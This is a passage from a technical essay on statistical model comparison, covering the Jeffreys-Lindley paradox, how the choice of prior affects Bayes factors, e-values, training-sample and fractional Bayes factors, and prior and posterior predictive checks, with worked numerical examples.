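With a million observations, the estimate is 0.002σ from zero. If the null is true, an estimate falls within that distance of zero 95% of the time. Under the alternative, where effects are typically about the size of σ, it does so 0.16% of the time. The result is slightly surprising if there is no effect, but much more surprising if there is an effect of the expected size. Jeffreys's rule was that "in each case we adopt the less remarkable coincidence", which here favors the null.

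The statistician Jack Good made the point without using a prior. Suppose a student names a specific alternative to a fair coin, such as a 0.57 probability of heads, and 16,700 tosses then give 8,517 heads, or 51%. The p-value is just below 0.01, but 51% is much closer to 50% than to 57%, and the data are more than 10⁵¹ times as probable under a fair coin as under the student's alternative. For any specific alternative the student names, there is a sample size at which a p-value this small favors the fair coin.

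Wagenmakers and Ly's *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2021) retells Good's example and traces the paradox to Jeffreys's papers of the 1930s. Dennis Lindley's *A Statistical Paradox* (1957) made it famous. Lindley concluded that a 5% result in a small sample doesn't mean the same as a 5% result in a large one, which casts doubt on the significance level as a measure of evidence. Jeffreys had seen nothing paradoxical in this. He thought any sensible measure of evidence had to depend on sample size, because 500 heads in 1,000 tosses support a fair coin more strongly than 5 heads in 10.

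Each row of the table describes a different data set, with a smaller estimated effect than the row before, so the table doesn't show that collecting more data pushes a Bayesian towards a false null. If the true effect is 0.02σ, z is typically around 2 with 10,000 observations, and the Bayes factor favours the null by about 14 to 1. With 100,000 observations, z is typically around 6.3, and the Bayes factor is about 1.5 million to 1 against the null.

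Cousins (2013) reports in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* that the Bayesian José Bernardo objects to what happens before that point. Bernardo finds it hard to accept a method that wrongly favours the null whenever the true value lies within a few standard errors of it. This is a real drawback, although a test at the 5% level also misses an effect of two standard errors about half the time. But the test then only fails to reject the null, whereas the Bayes factor can strongly favour it.

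### Stricter thresholds

One response is to require smaller p-values from larger samples. In the last column of the table, the p-value at which the evidence is evenly balanced drops from 0.10 to 0.0002. A fixed 5% threshold rejects 5% of true nulls however much data the scientist collects. If the threshold instead tightens at a suitable rate as the sample grows, the chance of either kind of error shrinks towards zero.

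Wagenmakers and Ly argue that the paradox undermines Fisher's reading of the p-value as a measure of evidence, but that followers of Neyman and Pearson can largely avoid it, without becoming Bayesians, by setting a lower significance threshold when power is high. With a million observations, a test can use a threshold far below 0.05 and still have almost perfect power against any effect large enough to matter. In 2016, Michael Naaman proposed an explicit rule in which the threshold falls faster than 1/√n.

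Other proposals set one lower threshold for everybody. In *Redefine Statistical Significance* (2018), Daniel Benjamin, James Berger and many colleagues recommended 0.005 for claims of new discoveries, partly because of ceilings like the ones above. Daniel Lakens and colleagues replied in *Justify Your Alpha* (2018) that researchers should choose and defend a threshold for each study. Lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the ceiling from 2.5 to 14, but the paradox still occurs in larger samples. With the prior used in the table, a p-value of exactly 0.005 favours the null once there are more than about 2,600 observations.

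Particle physicists already use a much stricter convention, usually claiming a discovery at five standard errors, a one-sided p-value of about 3 in 10 million, as they did for the Higgs boson in 2012. To reverse a result that strong, the prior under the alternative would have to be hundreds of thousands of times wider than the measurement error. Cousins says some experiments in the field are precise enough to reverse a result of four standard errors.

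Another approach still uses the p-value but corrects how it is converted into odds. *A universal robust bound for the intrinsic Bayes factor* (2024) criticises −e p ln p because, when the null is true, p-values are as scattered in large samples as in small ones, so the formula's support for the null does not accumulate as the sample grows. The paper proposes a bound that also depends on the sample size n and converges on the correct model as n increases. *Converting P-Values in Adaptive Robust Lower Bounds of Posterior Probabilities* (2017) introduced an earlier correction for sample size.

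In *Who Should Be Afraid of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox?* (2013), Aris Spanos defends classical testing by arguing that an analyst who rejects the null should then work out how large an effect the data support. With a million observations and p = 0.05, that effect is tiny. He considers it a fallacy to treat a rejection as equally good evidence for a given alternative at every sample size. Working out the effect size is good practice and removes most of the practical danger, but an analyst who does it accepts Lindley's point that the p-value alone doesn't measure the evidence.

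### Letting the prior shrink

Maurice Bartlett pointed out within the year that Lindley had left out the width of the alternative's prior, which affects how far the Bayes factor favours the null. If that prior is uniform over an infinite range, the Bayes factor favours the null infinitely, whatever the data, which Bartlett called a "silly answer". In *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013), Christian Robert treats the paradox as both a difference between two schools of statistics and a warning to Bayesians against using such priors to test hypotheses.

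Bartlett suggested that researchers who plan a large sample probably expect a small effect, so the prior should narrow in proportion to 1/√n. The paradox then disappears. For example, if the prior is always three standard errors wide, the null has a posterior probability of 0.36 at a p-value of 0.05, whatever the sample size. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) gets a similar result from priors that express complete indifference to the sample size.

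Wagenmakers and Ly object that, with a prior like this, no amount of data can strongly support the null. In the example, even an estimate of exactly zero favours it by only 3.2 to 1. They add that researchers collect large samples for many other reasons, such as generous funding or a cheap online survey, and that in observational studies nobody plans the sample size. Bartlett's argument works when the sample size reflects what the researchers expected, but not as a general rule.

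### Can a null be exactly true?

The paradox arises only if the null has a substantial prior probability of its own. Suppose a city records 49,581 births of boys and 48,870 of girls. If boys and girls are equally likely, the two-sided p-value is 0.023. Against an alternative in which the share of boys could be anything from 0 to 1, the Bayes factor favours exactly equal chances by 19 to 1, so the null has a probability of 95% if the two hypotheses had equal prior probabilities.

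Hardly anyone should believe that figure, because Arbuthnot's 82 years of London births had already made exactly equal chances very hard to defend. If the question is only whether boys are more likely than girls, a uniform prior with no special weight on one half gives a 98.8% probability that they are. The one-sided p-value is 1.2%, so the two methods agree.

George Casella and Roger Berger (not the James Berger cited elsewhere) showed in 1987 that p-values and posterior probabilities often agree for one-sided questions. They attributed the conflict in other cases to the lump of prior probability placed on the null. *P values overstate the evidence against the null* (2016), a post on Error Statistics, defends their view and calls it perverse that the recommended priors can turn a highly significant result into evidence for the null. Casella and Berger also objected that researchers don't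 run experiments they expect to fail half the time. This objection applies to the probability of 0.29 at p = 0.05, which assumes equal priors, but not to the ceiling of 2.5 to 1, which holds whatever the null's prior probability.

Many statisticians doubt that exact nulls are ever credible. Cousins quotes Joseph Kadane, who looked for 15 years for a null he could seriously believe and found only one, in a test of an astrologer. Cousins answers that physicists meet such nulls regularly. Most of them believe that the photon's mass is exactly zero, and they expect the current theory of particles to survive as a limiting case of any better one, as Newton's laws did. In his account, the paradox arises only when the null's range of values is much narrower than the measurement error, which must itself be much narrower than the alternative's prior. Particle physics often meets these conditions, but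 a social survey might not.

For an approximate null, the first of these requirements limits the sample size. *Testing Precise Hypotheses* (Berger and Delampady, 1987), cited by Sellke and colleagues, gives the rule that an exact null can stand in for a small range if the range extends less than a quarter of a standard error on either side. If a drug company regards any effect below 0.01σ as negligible, the approximation holds only up to about 600 observations, so the bottom rows of the paradox table don't apply.

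Wagenmakers and Ly argue that the paradox survives as long as the sceptic's prior is more concentrated around zero than the proponent's. Suppose the sceptic no longer claims that the effect is exactly zero, but gives it a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.01σ. With a million observations and z = 1.96, the Bayes factor still favours the sceptic by 98 to 1. But the p-value of 0.05 comes from testing an effect of exactly zero. Testing the sceptic's new model gives a p-value of 0.85, which doesn't conflict with the Bayes factor.

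This supports Wijayatunga (2025), in *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, who traces the paradox to using an exact null in place of a small acceptable range, so that a result can be statistically significant without being practically significant. Jan Sprenger reached a related conclusion in *Testing a Precise Null Hypothesis* (2013). He thinks neither school resolves the paradox satisfactorily, and prefers a method of Bernardo's that measures how much predictive accuracy a scientist would lose by using the null. This is a sensible way to judge a convenient approximation, but it doesn't answer the physicist's question about the photon, and the disagreement remains in that case.

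### Bayes factors with a guaranteed error rate

The two schools do share some ground. If the null has no free parameters, the limit given earlier for two definite models also holds for Bayes factors: when the null is true, a Bayes factor of 20 or more against it has a probability of at most 1 in 20. This follows because the average of B10 under the null is at most 1:

Σ P(D|M0) × P(D|M1)/P(D|M0) = Σ P(D|M1) ≤ 1

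If B10 reached 20 in more than a twentieth of cases, this average would be above 1. The result holds for any prior on the alternative's parameters, even a poorly chosen one, as long as the analyst fixes it before seeing the data.

The guarantee is usually very conservative. With 100 observations and the normal prior used earlier, B10 reaches 20 only when z is at least 3.27, which happens about once in 900 experiments if the null is true. Requiring a Bayes factor of 20 is therefore much stricter than requiring p < 0.05.

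Statisticians have built a theory of testing on this property. An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from the data, whose average is at most 1 if the null is true. Vovk and Wang, in *E-values* (2019), describe it as the result of a bet against the null. A gambler stakes 1 dollar at odds that would be fair or unfavourable if the null were true, and an e-value of 20 means the stake has grown to 20 dollars. If a second experiment is independent of the first, the gambler can stake all 20 dollars on it, so the two e-values multiply. Multiplying two p-values of 0.05 doesn't give a valid p-value of 0.0025.

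A p-value can also be converted into an e-value. According to *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (2009), the odds that a valid conversion assigns against the null must average at most 1 when p is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The odds 1/(−e p ln p) fail this condition. Their average is infinite because the formula uses whichever ξ gives the highest odds against the null at each p-value. An analyst who fixes ξ at one half beforehand gets valid odds of 1/(2√p). These are 2.2 at p = 0.05, 5 at p = 0.01 and 16 at p = 0.001, and they reach 20 only when p falls to about 0.0006.

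The link between Bayes factors and e-values is weaker when the null has parameters of its own. Suppose that under the null a coin's chance of heads is either 0.5 or 0.6, with equal prior probabilities, and under the alternative it is 0.7. For one toss, B10 is 0.7/0.55 = 1.27 for heads and 0.3/0.45 = 0.67 for tails. Its average is 0.97 if the true chance is 0.5 but 1.03 if it is 0.6. The Bayes factor is not an e-value, because an e-value's average must be at most 1 for every value the null allows. *Rescaled Bayes factors* (2024) shows that rescaling can often fix this, but acknowledges that other methods may be more powerful. In this example, dividing by 1.03 is enough.

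The guarantee is also weaker for any particular alternative than it is for the null. By the same argument with the models exchanged, a Bayes factor of 146 or more in favour of the null has a probability of at most 1 in 146 under the alternative, but that probability is an average over the alternative's prior on the effect size. If the true effect is 0.002σ, an experiment with a million observations will produce a Bayes factor at least that misleading about half the time.

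## How the choice of prior changes the comparison

When a model with no free parameters is true, large Bayes factors against it are rare, whatever the prior on its rival's parameters. But the size of the Bayes factor still depends heavily on that prior, even when the data constrain the parameters so well that the prior hardly affects their estimated values. This sensitivity to the prior is the strongest objection to comparing models by their marginal likelihoods.

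### One measurement, three priors

Suppose again that model 0 fixes θ at 0, model 1 gives it a uniform prior centred on 0, and a measurement lies three standard errors from 0. The table makes the prior ten times wider at each step, with θ in units of the standard error:

| Half-width of the prior | Best estimate of θ | 95% interval for θ | χ² of model 1 | B10 | Probability of model 0 at equal priors |
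|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1.04 to 4.96 | 0 | 11.3 | 8% |
| 100 | 3 | 1.04 to 4.96 | 0 | 1.13 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1.04 to 4.96 | 0 | 0.113 | 90% |

Model 0 has a χ² of 9 and a p-value of 0.0027 in every row. The estimate of θ depends on the prior only through the ratio of its densities at different values of θ, which is 1 for a uniform prior. But the marginal likelihood depends on the density itself, which is 1/20, 1/200 or 1/2,000.

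More data do not remove the comparison's dependence on the prior. *Fractional Bayes Factors for Model Comparison* (O'Hagan, 1995) suggests that it is almost as if there were a "law of conservation of sensitivity". As the sample grows, the estimates within each model depend less on the prior, and the comparison between models can depend on it more. When the likelihood is broad, the evidence averages over a wide range of the prior, so a change in the prior's shape makes little difference. As more data narrow the likelihood, the evidence comes to depend on the prior density near a single parameter value, which a small change in shape can alter a great deal.

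David Draper, commenting on O'Hagan's paper, was surprised by this concern because the prior's contribution to the logarithm of the Bayes factor stays bounded as data accumulate. If the measurement error shrank to a tenth of its size and the estimate stayed the same, z would be 30. The likelihood ratio would be e⁴⁵⁰, and no plausible prior could outweigh it. The choice of prior matters most for moderately strong results, which are also the ones scientists argue about.

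Amendola, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *The distribution of Bayes' factor*, give an extreme example. They generated data points around the line y = 1 + 0.6x and compared a horizontal line with a sloping one. The sloping line fitted clearly better, but when its slope had a normal prior with a standard deviation of one million, the Bayes factor favoured the horizontal line by about 130 to 1. It favoured the sloping line only when the standard deviation was below about 7,000.

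### Priors with an infinite range

An analyst who knows nothing about θ may want a uniform prior over all real numbers. Statisticians call such a prior improper because any positive constant density c integrates to infinity instead of 1. This usually causes no problem in estimation, because c cancels out of Bayes' theorem.

In the comparison above, c appears in Z1 but not in Z0, so it does not cancel:

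B10 = c √(2π) e^(z²/2)

At z = 3 the Bayes factor is 226c, and nothing determines the prior density c. Setting c to 1 makes the answer depend on the units of θ. If θ is a weight, an analyst who sets the density to 1 per milligram gets a Bayes factor 1,000 times larger than one who sets it to 1 per gram.

Dennis Lindley, another commentator on O'Hagan's paper, pointed out that a uniform prior over all numbers does not give a probability that θ is positive. That probability is 1/2 on a range from −n to n, but 3/4 on a range from −n to 3n. Both ranges cover every number as n grows, so the analyst can get any limit by choosing how the range grows.

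Replacing an infinite prior width with a very large one does not help, because the Bayes factor then depends on the width chosen. Berger and Pericchi (2001) advise never comparing models using such arbitrary vague priors in *Objective Bayesian Methods for Model Selection*.

Improper priors are safer for a parameter that both models share, such as an unknown measurement error, because the same c then appears in both marginal likelihoods. But the parameter must mean the same thing in each model. Berger and Pericchi describe two models of a car's fuel consumption, one using only the car's weight and the other using weight and engine size. Heavier cars tend to have bigger engines, so the weight coefficient is larger in the model that leaves engine size out. An expert might expect a coefficient of about 0.8 in the weight-only model and 0.5 in the other.

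### Is the prior part of the model?

Many Bayesians, including Trotta, treat the prior as part of the model, so they regard the three rows of the table as three different models. Adrian Smith, replying to O'Hagan, described a model as a machine for predicting observations, which can predict nothing until its parameters have a proper prior. With a half-width of 1,000, model 1 assigns a 99% probability to θ being more than 10 standard errors from zero. The measurement was 3, and this poor prediction correctly lowers the Bayes factor for model 1.

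Amendola and colleagues accept this reply when the prior comes from sound physical or mathematical principles. They object to flat priors with wide, subjectively chosen limits. An analyst might set limits of ±1,000 on θ just to avoid cutting off the fit. That is harmless in estimation, but in a model comparison it implies that θ is probably very large, which the analyst never meant to claim.

The Bayes factor correctly compares the models as specified, including their priors. But if nobody believes one of those priors, the result provides little evidence for or against the theory that the model is supposed to represent.

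### Choosing a prior deliberately

The best remedy is to use a prior that expresses what scientists knew before the measurement. Lindley told statisticians to use the scientist's prior instead of their own, and said that no one who thinks about what θ means has an improper prior.

Prior knowledge of the possible alternatives can reverse a conclusion. A buyer's four weighings of a supposed 100-gram bar averaged 101.3 grams, with a standard error of 0.5 grams. These readings seem to count against 100 grams, but if the supplier makes only 100-gram and 104-gram bars, they favour 100 grams by about 73,000 to 1.

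The prior can come from theory or earlier data, as long as the analyst does not count the earlier data again in the comparison. Often neither is available. Berger and Pericchi think that when there are many models, specifying careful priors for every parameter is essentially impossible and a waste of the experts' limited time. In their experience, almost everyone uses default methods instead.

Another remedy is to report the Bayes factor for a range of priors. At z = 3, B10 is about 113 divided by the prior's half-width in standard errors, as long as the prior extends well beyond the measurement. The data therefore favour model 1 for any such half-width below 113, and readers can decide whether a wider prior would be reasonable. However, this approach may not give a single answer. If reasonable priors favour different models, choosing between the models requires more knowledge about the parameter.

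A third option is a conventional prior. Jeffreys recommended a Cauchy distribution for testing whether a mean is zero. The Cauchy is a bell-shaped curve with much heavier tails than the normal. He centred it on zero and set its width by σ, the standard deviation of a single observation. If the measurement at z = 3 is the average of 100 observations, this prior gives a B10 of about 6.5, the same as a uniform prior with a half-width of 17 standard errors.

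Jeffreys's prior has heavy tails so that, when σ is unknown, support for the null falls to zero as the estimated effect grows without limit. With some convenient priors that have normal tails, that support never falls below a fixed minimum above zero.

Anyone can inspect a conventional prior, but statisticians have mostly had to devise these priors one problem at a time. Using one also means assuming that σ is a sensible guide to the size of the effect, which it may not be. For example, the scatter of a balance's readings is a poor guide to how far a bar's weight is likely to be from its label.

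### Using part of the data to form the prior

An analyst can turn an improper prior into a proper one by setting aside a few observations, called the training sample, and using them to calculate a posterior for the parameters. The unknown constant c cancels in this calculation. The posterior then becomes the prior for comparing the models on the remaining data.

The drawback is that the training data no longer help to choose between the models. *Bayesian model selection* (2021), which applies the method to fundamental physical constants, calls this a sacrifice and recommends the smallest possible training sample. *A universal robust bound for the intrinsic Bayes factor* notes that the result now depends on which observations the analyst sets aside, although *Bayesian model selection* says that the method depends on nothing arbitrary.

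The buyer's weighings show how much this can matter. Model 0 fixes the weight at 100 grams, and model 1 starts with an improper uniform prior on the weight. One reading is enough to make that prior proper:

| Reading used for training | B10 from the other three readings |
|---|---|
| 101.5 g | 4.8 |
| 100.3 g | 14 |
| 102.3 g | 1.04 |
| 101.1 g | 8.0 |

Using 102.3 grams for training removes the reading that counts most against 100 grams. The other three readings then barely favour either model.

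Berger and Pericchi's intrinsic Bayes factor averages the Bayes factors from all possible training samples. For these readings, the ordinary average is 7.0, the median 6.4 and the geometric mean 4.9. Berger and Pericchi recommend the median to anyone who wants a single default method. The calculation can be slow when there are many possible training samples. Because every reading is used for both training and comparison, the average is not itself a Bayes factor from any one prior, although it is often close to such a Bayes factor in large samples.

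O'Hagan's fractional Bayes factor avoids choosing a training sample. It uses a fraction b of the information in all the data, by raising the likelihood to the power b, and leaves the rest for the comparison. When the only unknown is a mean and the errors are normal,

B10 = √b × e^((1 − b)z²/2)

The buyer's average is 2.6 standard errors from 100 grams. With b = 1/4, equivalent to one reading out of four, B10 is 6.3. O'Hagan recommends a larger b when the prior is doubtful or the data may contain outliers, but this leaves less information to compare the models. His most cautious rule sets b to 1/2 for four readings, which lowers B10 to 3.8.

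This formula is the same as the one for a normal prior centred on the null value, with a variance of (1/b − 1) times the squared standard error. Choosing b = 1/4 is therefore the same as giving the bar's weight a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.87 grams. At z = 3, setting b to 0.1, 0.01 and 0.0001 gives Bayes factors of 18, 8.6 and 0.9. Berger and Pericchi conclude that letting the investigator choose b amounts to asking for a subjective prior.

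O'Hagan replies that b has a much narrower range of reasonable values than c, and that the Bayes factor will almost always favour the same model throughout that range. But b is usually set to the size of the smallest possible training sample divided by the number of observations, and Steffen Lauritzen objects that sample size is a "fragile concept". If the buyer had written down only the average of the four readings, there would be one observation, so b and the Bayes factor would both be 1.

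O'Hagan compares several of these methods on 15 of Charles Darwin's measurements, some of them outliers. He rescales the data and tests whether their mean is 1, assuming a standard deviation of 1. One way of averaging over training samples gives a Bayes factor of 3,364 in favour of a mean of 1, because a single outlier dominates the average. The version that Berger and Pericchi recommend gives 6.6, the geometric mean gives 20.8, and the fractional Bayes factor is 3.8.

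The recommended methods therefore agree fairly well, but both models are wrong about the scatter. If the mean is 1, χ² is 49.9 with 15 degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of about 0.00001. Fitting the mean hardly lowers χ², because the average, 1.05, is already close to 1.

Methods that use training samples can also choose the wrong model in simulations where one of the models is true. *On the safe use of prior densities for Bayesian model selection* (2022) tested intrinsic Bayes factors, which use training samples, on data simulated from each of two models. They made very few errors when one model had generated the data, but when the other had, they chose the wrong model more often than the right one for some parameter values.

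### Can the verbal scale be trusted?

Changing the prior can change the Bayes factor and therefore its label on the Jeffreys scale. Nesseris and García-Bellido (2013), in *Is the Jeffreys' scale a reliable tool for Bayesian model comparison*, tested the scale on 31 simulated data points. They generated the points from a smooth curve with a single peak, added noise, and fitted polynomials with different numbers of parameters.

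In one comparison, a polynomial with 4 parameters was favoured over one with 14 by only 3.3 to 1 (ln B = 1.2). With a different prior, polynomials with 4 and 10 parameters were equally favoured. Polynomials with around ten parameters were also favoured over the curve that had generated the data, by enough to count as strong evidence against that curve. Nesseris and García-Bellido blame the scale's fixed thresholds for these results and say they are not criticising the Bayes factor.

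Part of the problem is their priors, which were uniform, centred on the best fit, and three or seven times as wide as the parameter's fitted error. Nobody could have chosen such a prior before seeing the data, and it penalises extra parameters only lightly. For a single parameter, a prior three fitted errors wide multiplies the best likelihood by 0.72, compared with 0.125 for the narrowest prior in the table at the start of this section. The study shows that a label such as "strong" cannot make up for an unreasonable prior, but it is weaker evidence about how the scale performs with priors that scientists hold.

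Another criticism of fixed thresholds comes from Jenkins and Peacock (2010), who, in *The power of Bayesian evidence in astronomy*, find no obvious relationship between the odds and how often a test based on them would be wrong. The odds also depend on which models are included. Suppose 149 rivals each fit as well as the null, and all 150 models have equal priors. The combined odds against the null are then 149 to 1, which just passes the common threshold of 148, even though no rival fits better than the null.

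### How much the Bayes factor varies between data sets

Jenkins and Peacock also warn that the Bayes factor is noisy, because repeating an experiment gives different data. Suppose the true value of θ is 3 standard errors and the prior has a half-width of 10 standard errors. About two-thirds of measurements will fall between 2 and 4 standard errors, and B10 is 0.93 for a measurement of 2 and 374 for a measurement of 4.

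Joachimi, Köhlinger and colleagues (2021), in *When tension is just a fluctuation*, measured this scatter in a realistic case. They simulated 100 data sets of 130 points each from a survey of weak gravitational lensing, the slight distortion of galaxies' images by matter in front of them. One model used the same seven parameters for all the data, and the other gave one group of galaxies its own copy of those parameters. The simulated data were consistent with a single set of parameters.

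The logarithm of each marginal likelihood had a standard deviation of 7.9, about what the chi-squared distribution predicts. With 130 points and seven parameters, χ² has a standard deviation of 15.7, and the log-likelihood varies by half as much.

Most of this noise affected both models equally and cancelled in the Bayes factor. The logarithm of the Bayes factor had a standard deviation of only 1.25, or a factor of 3.5 in the odds, which is still enough to move a result from one label to another.

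When Joachimi and colleagues gave one group of galaxies a large error in distance, the standard deviation rose to 7.3, or a factor of about 1,500. But the logarithm was then about −23, or odds of 10 billion to 1 for separate parameters, so scatter of that size would rarely change which model was favoured.

They also analysed the survey's real data with a statistic called suspiciousness, which adds back the information penalty in each marginal likelihood. This leaves the difference in average fit, which does not depend on the width of the prior as long as the prior comfortably covers the posterior. But suspiciousness no longer penalises a model for spreading its predictions too widely. The galaxy groups disagreed by 1.6 standard deviations in the usual calculation, which fell to 1.1 after allowing for scatter.

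Joachimi and colleagues suggest compressing the data to reduce the noise. They compressed measurements of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, into six numbers. A model with six parameters fitted these almost perfectly, so its marginal likelihood hardly varied. However, the comparison can still vary when one model's marginal likelihood does not. In the example with one measurement, the data are already a single number and Z1 is always 1/20, but B10 varies because Z0 does.

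A strict Bayesian would object to putting an error bar on the odds, because the odds depend only on the observed data, and the likelihood already allows for noise. Other data sets matter when planning an experiment or choosing a threshold for future decisions, but they do not make the odds from the present data less certain unless the assumed models or priors are in doubt.

### Using the Bayes factor as a test statistic

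Amendola and colleagues propose treating the Bayes factor as a random variable and calculating a p-value from its distribution. For the measurement of θ, twice the logarithm of B10 is z² plus a constant that depends on the width of the prior. A wider prior shifts the observed value and the whole distribution by the same amount, so the p-value is 0.0027 for all three priors in the table.

Researchers used 557 supernovae to compare a model that fixed a parameter describing dark energy with one that let it vary. When they multiplied the variances of the priors by 100, the Bayes factor in favour of the fixed value rose from 1.5 to 8.6. They then simulated 100,000 data sets under each model. The two distributions of the Bayes factor were nearly the same, so they concluded that the data could not separate the models, whichever prior they used.

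This approach removes the dependence on wide priors by returning to a classical test. For nested linear models with wide priors, the p-value equals that of the likelihood ratio test. An analyst who wants the probability of a model still has to choose a prior.

Amendola and colleagues also say that their method can reject both models, which an ordinary Bayes factor cannot do. In an example comparing a straight line with a quadratic curve, one value of the Bayes factor has a p-value of 0.0006 under the line and 0.0017 under the curve. But they simulated the curve with its curvature set to 1, and a smaller curvature could fit the same data well. With wide priors, their statistic depends only on the difference between the two models' χ² values, so an unsuspected fault that added 50 to both would not change the p-value.

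## Checking fit when every model on the list may be wrong

Bayesian comparison also fails to reveal a fault that adds 50 to every model's χ². The fault multiplies each likelihood by the same factor, e⁻²⁵, which cancels because the posterior probabilities of the listed models must sum to 1. The best model can therefore have a posterior probability close to 1 even when every model on the list fits badly. In one case, a model with a p-value of 0.0001 had a posterior probability of 0.99995.

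When every model on the list is wrong, more data can make an analyst more confident in one of them. Suppose a coin is fair, but an analyst considers only two models, one with a 40% chance of heads and one with a 60% chance, and gives them equal priors. In 10,000 tosses the coin lands heads 5,050 times, which is ordinary for a fair coin. Each head is 1.5 times as probable under the 60% model, and each tail is 1.5 times as probable under the 40% model. The surplus of 100 heads therefore favours the 60% model by 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1. Yet the result is 19 standard deviations below the 6,000 heads expected under that model, where the standard deviation is 49. A surplus of 100 tails would have been just as ordinary, and would have made the analyst equally sure of the 40% model.

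Statisticians call a problem M-closed if the true model is on the list and M-open if it is not. In the first case, enough informative data will normally drive the posterior probability of the true model towards 1. Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, describe what happens in the second. Each model has a divergence d from the truth, which is the long-run average per observation of ln(true probability / model's probability). If d* is the lowest divergence on the list, then after n observations a model's posterior probability is roughly proportional to

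prior × e^(−n(d − d*))

The posterior settles on whichever model has the lowest divergence, even if that model is far from the truth. That model may not give the best predictions, or accurate values for the quantities a scientist cares about. In the coin example both models have a divergence of 0.0204, so the posterior doesn't settle on either. As the tosses accumulate, it keeps swinging between near certainty in one wrong model and near certainty in the other.

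### Adding "none of these" to the list

Adding the hypothesis that every listed model is false doesn't work, because nobody can compute its likelihood. The astrophysicist Lucy (2015) makes this point in *Frequentist tests for Bayesian models*, citing a textbook by Sivia and Skilling. The likelihood would be an average over all the unlisted models, weighted by their priors, and an analyst who could write down that average could have listed the models. For the coin, "none of these" includes a fair coin, which makes the data about 10⁸⁰ times as probable as the 60% model does, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, which makes them far less probable. Gelman and Shalizi add that even if someone could calculate this likelihood, including it would generally change the posterior substantially.

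Leaving models off the list does not affect the odds between two that are on it. The data still favour a 60% chance of heads over a 40% chance by 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1. But the resulting posterior assumes that one of these two models is true, so it is a mistake to read it as the probability, without that assumption, that the coin has a 60% chance of heads.

### Is the marginal likelihood surprisingly low?

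The statistician George Box wanted scientists to use one kind of reasoning to estimate parameters and another to criticise models. His paper *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980) starts from the fact that a model with a prior gives a joint probability to the data y and the parameters θ, which splits into two factors:

p(y, θ|M) = p(θ|y, M) × p(y|M)

The first factor is the posterior, which scientists use for estimation. The second is the prior predictive distribution, the model's forecast of the data before anyone has seen them. Its value at the observed data is the marginal likelihood. Box proposed checking whether that value is low by the model's own standards, using the probability

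P( p(y|M) ≤ p(y_observed|M) | M )

To estimate the probability that a model would produce data with a marginal likelihood as low as that of the real data, an analyst can draw parameter values from the prior, simulate a data set from each, and find the fraction of simulated data sets with a marginal likelihood that low.

Suppose the supplier's bars vary around 100 grams with a standard deviation of 1 gram, and the buyer's balance also has a standard deviation of 1 gram. Before weighing a bar, the buyer should expect a reading of around 100 grams with a variance of 2. A reading of 103 grams is then 2.1 standard deviations from 100 grams, and Box's probability, which is calculated without any rival model, is 0.034.

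Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, show that this check becomes an ordinary chi-squared test, with one degree of freedom per measurement, if the prior fixes the mean and variance of normal measurements almost exactly. But if the prior is very vague, the check has little power to detect a bad fit. If the buyer thought the bar's weight could differ from 100 grams by 1,000 grams or so, a reading of 103 grams would give a probability of 0.998.

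The overall check does not show what is wrong, so Bailey and Box prefer a series of narrower ones. An analyst first examines the residuals for signs that the errors are not normal or independent, then compares the scatter of the data, and finally their average, with the prior. In their example, ten measurements have an average of 4.20 and a variance of 0.60. The prior put the mean near 2, with a variance of 5, and the error variance near 1/3. The observed variance is 1.8 times the prior value, and the average is about one standard error from 2 once the prior's uncertainty is included. Neither result is unusual. The residual checks can still be used when the prior is vague, because they do not depend on it.

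Box accepted that Bayes' theorem can help judge the relative plausibility of several models. But in *Ecumenism in statistics*, Box (1982) held that it "cannot deal with the most essential part of inferential criticism", because its conclusions are conditional on the models.

### Simulating data from the fitted model

A more popular method simulates data from the posterior instead of the prior. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, set out the steps of this posterior predictive check:

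1. Draw a set of parameter values from the posterior.
2. Use these values to simulate a replicated data set of the same size as the real one.
3. Choose a measure of discrepancy, such as χ², and calculate it for both data sets using the same parameter values.
4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the replicated data have at least as large a discrepancy as the real data.

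This helps when nobody can count the degrees of freedom. In one experiment, Gelman reconstructed an image of a slice of brain from about 6 million gamma-ray counts, sorted into 22,464 bins. The best image had a χ² of about 30,000. Even with no fitted parameters, a true model should give about 22,464, with a standard deviation of 212, so something was clearly wrong. If a better model had brought χ² down to 20,000, whether the fit was acceptable would have depended on how many degrees of freedom a continuous image uses up, and no simple formula gives that number.

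Gelman and colleagues also studied deaths among people aged 35 to 64 who held a certain insurance policy. Their model required the death rate to rise with age at a pace that never slowed. It had 30 rates for 30 data points, but the constraint left the best-fitting curve with essentially four free parameters. The lowest possible χ² was 29.3, and the p-value depends on what the analyst compares this with:

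| Comparison | p-value |
|---|---|
| Chi-squared distribution with 30 − 4 = 26 degrees of freedom | 0.30 |
| Data simulated from the best-fitting curve, refitted each time | 0.16 |
| Data simulated from the posterior, refitted each time | 0.10 |
| The four steps above, without refitting | 0.063 |

None of these would lead to rejection at the 5% level. But a plot of the replicated data showed that the fit was worst at the oldest ages. Deaths fell from 12 at age 62 to 6 at age 63, although nearly as many people were insured. The model required the death rate to keep rising with age.

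### Using the data twice

The main criticism of posterior predictive checks is that they use the same data to fit and test the model. Suppose the buyer has a nearly flat prior on the bar's weight and the balance shows 103 grams. The posterior is centred on 103, so half of the replicated readings are above 103 and the p-value is 0.5, as it would be for any other reading.

The problem is less extreme with an informative prior. If the buyer knows that bar weights vary around 100 grams with a standard deviation of 1 gram, a reading of 103 grams gives a posterior centred on 101.5 grams, and replicated readings have a standard deviation of 1.22 grams. The two-sided p-value is then 0.22, compared with 0.034 for Box's check. It is 0.05 or less only when the reading is at least 4.8 grams from 100. If the model is true, that happens about 7 times in 10,000, whereas a calibrated p-value would be that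 low 500 times in 10,000.

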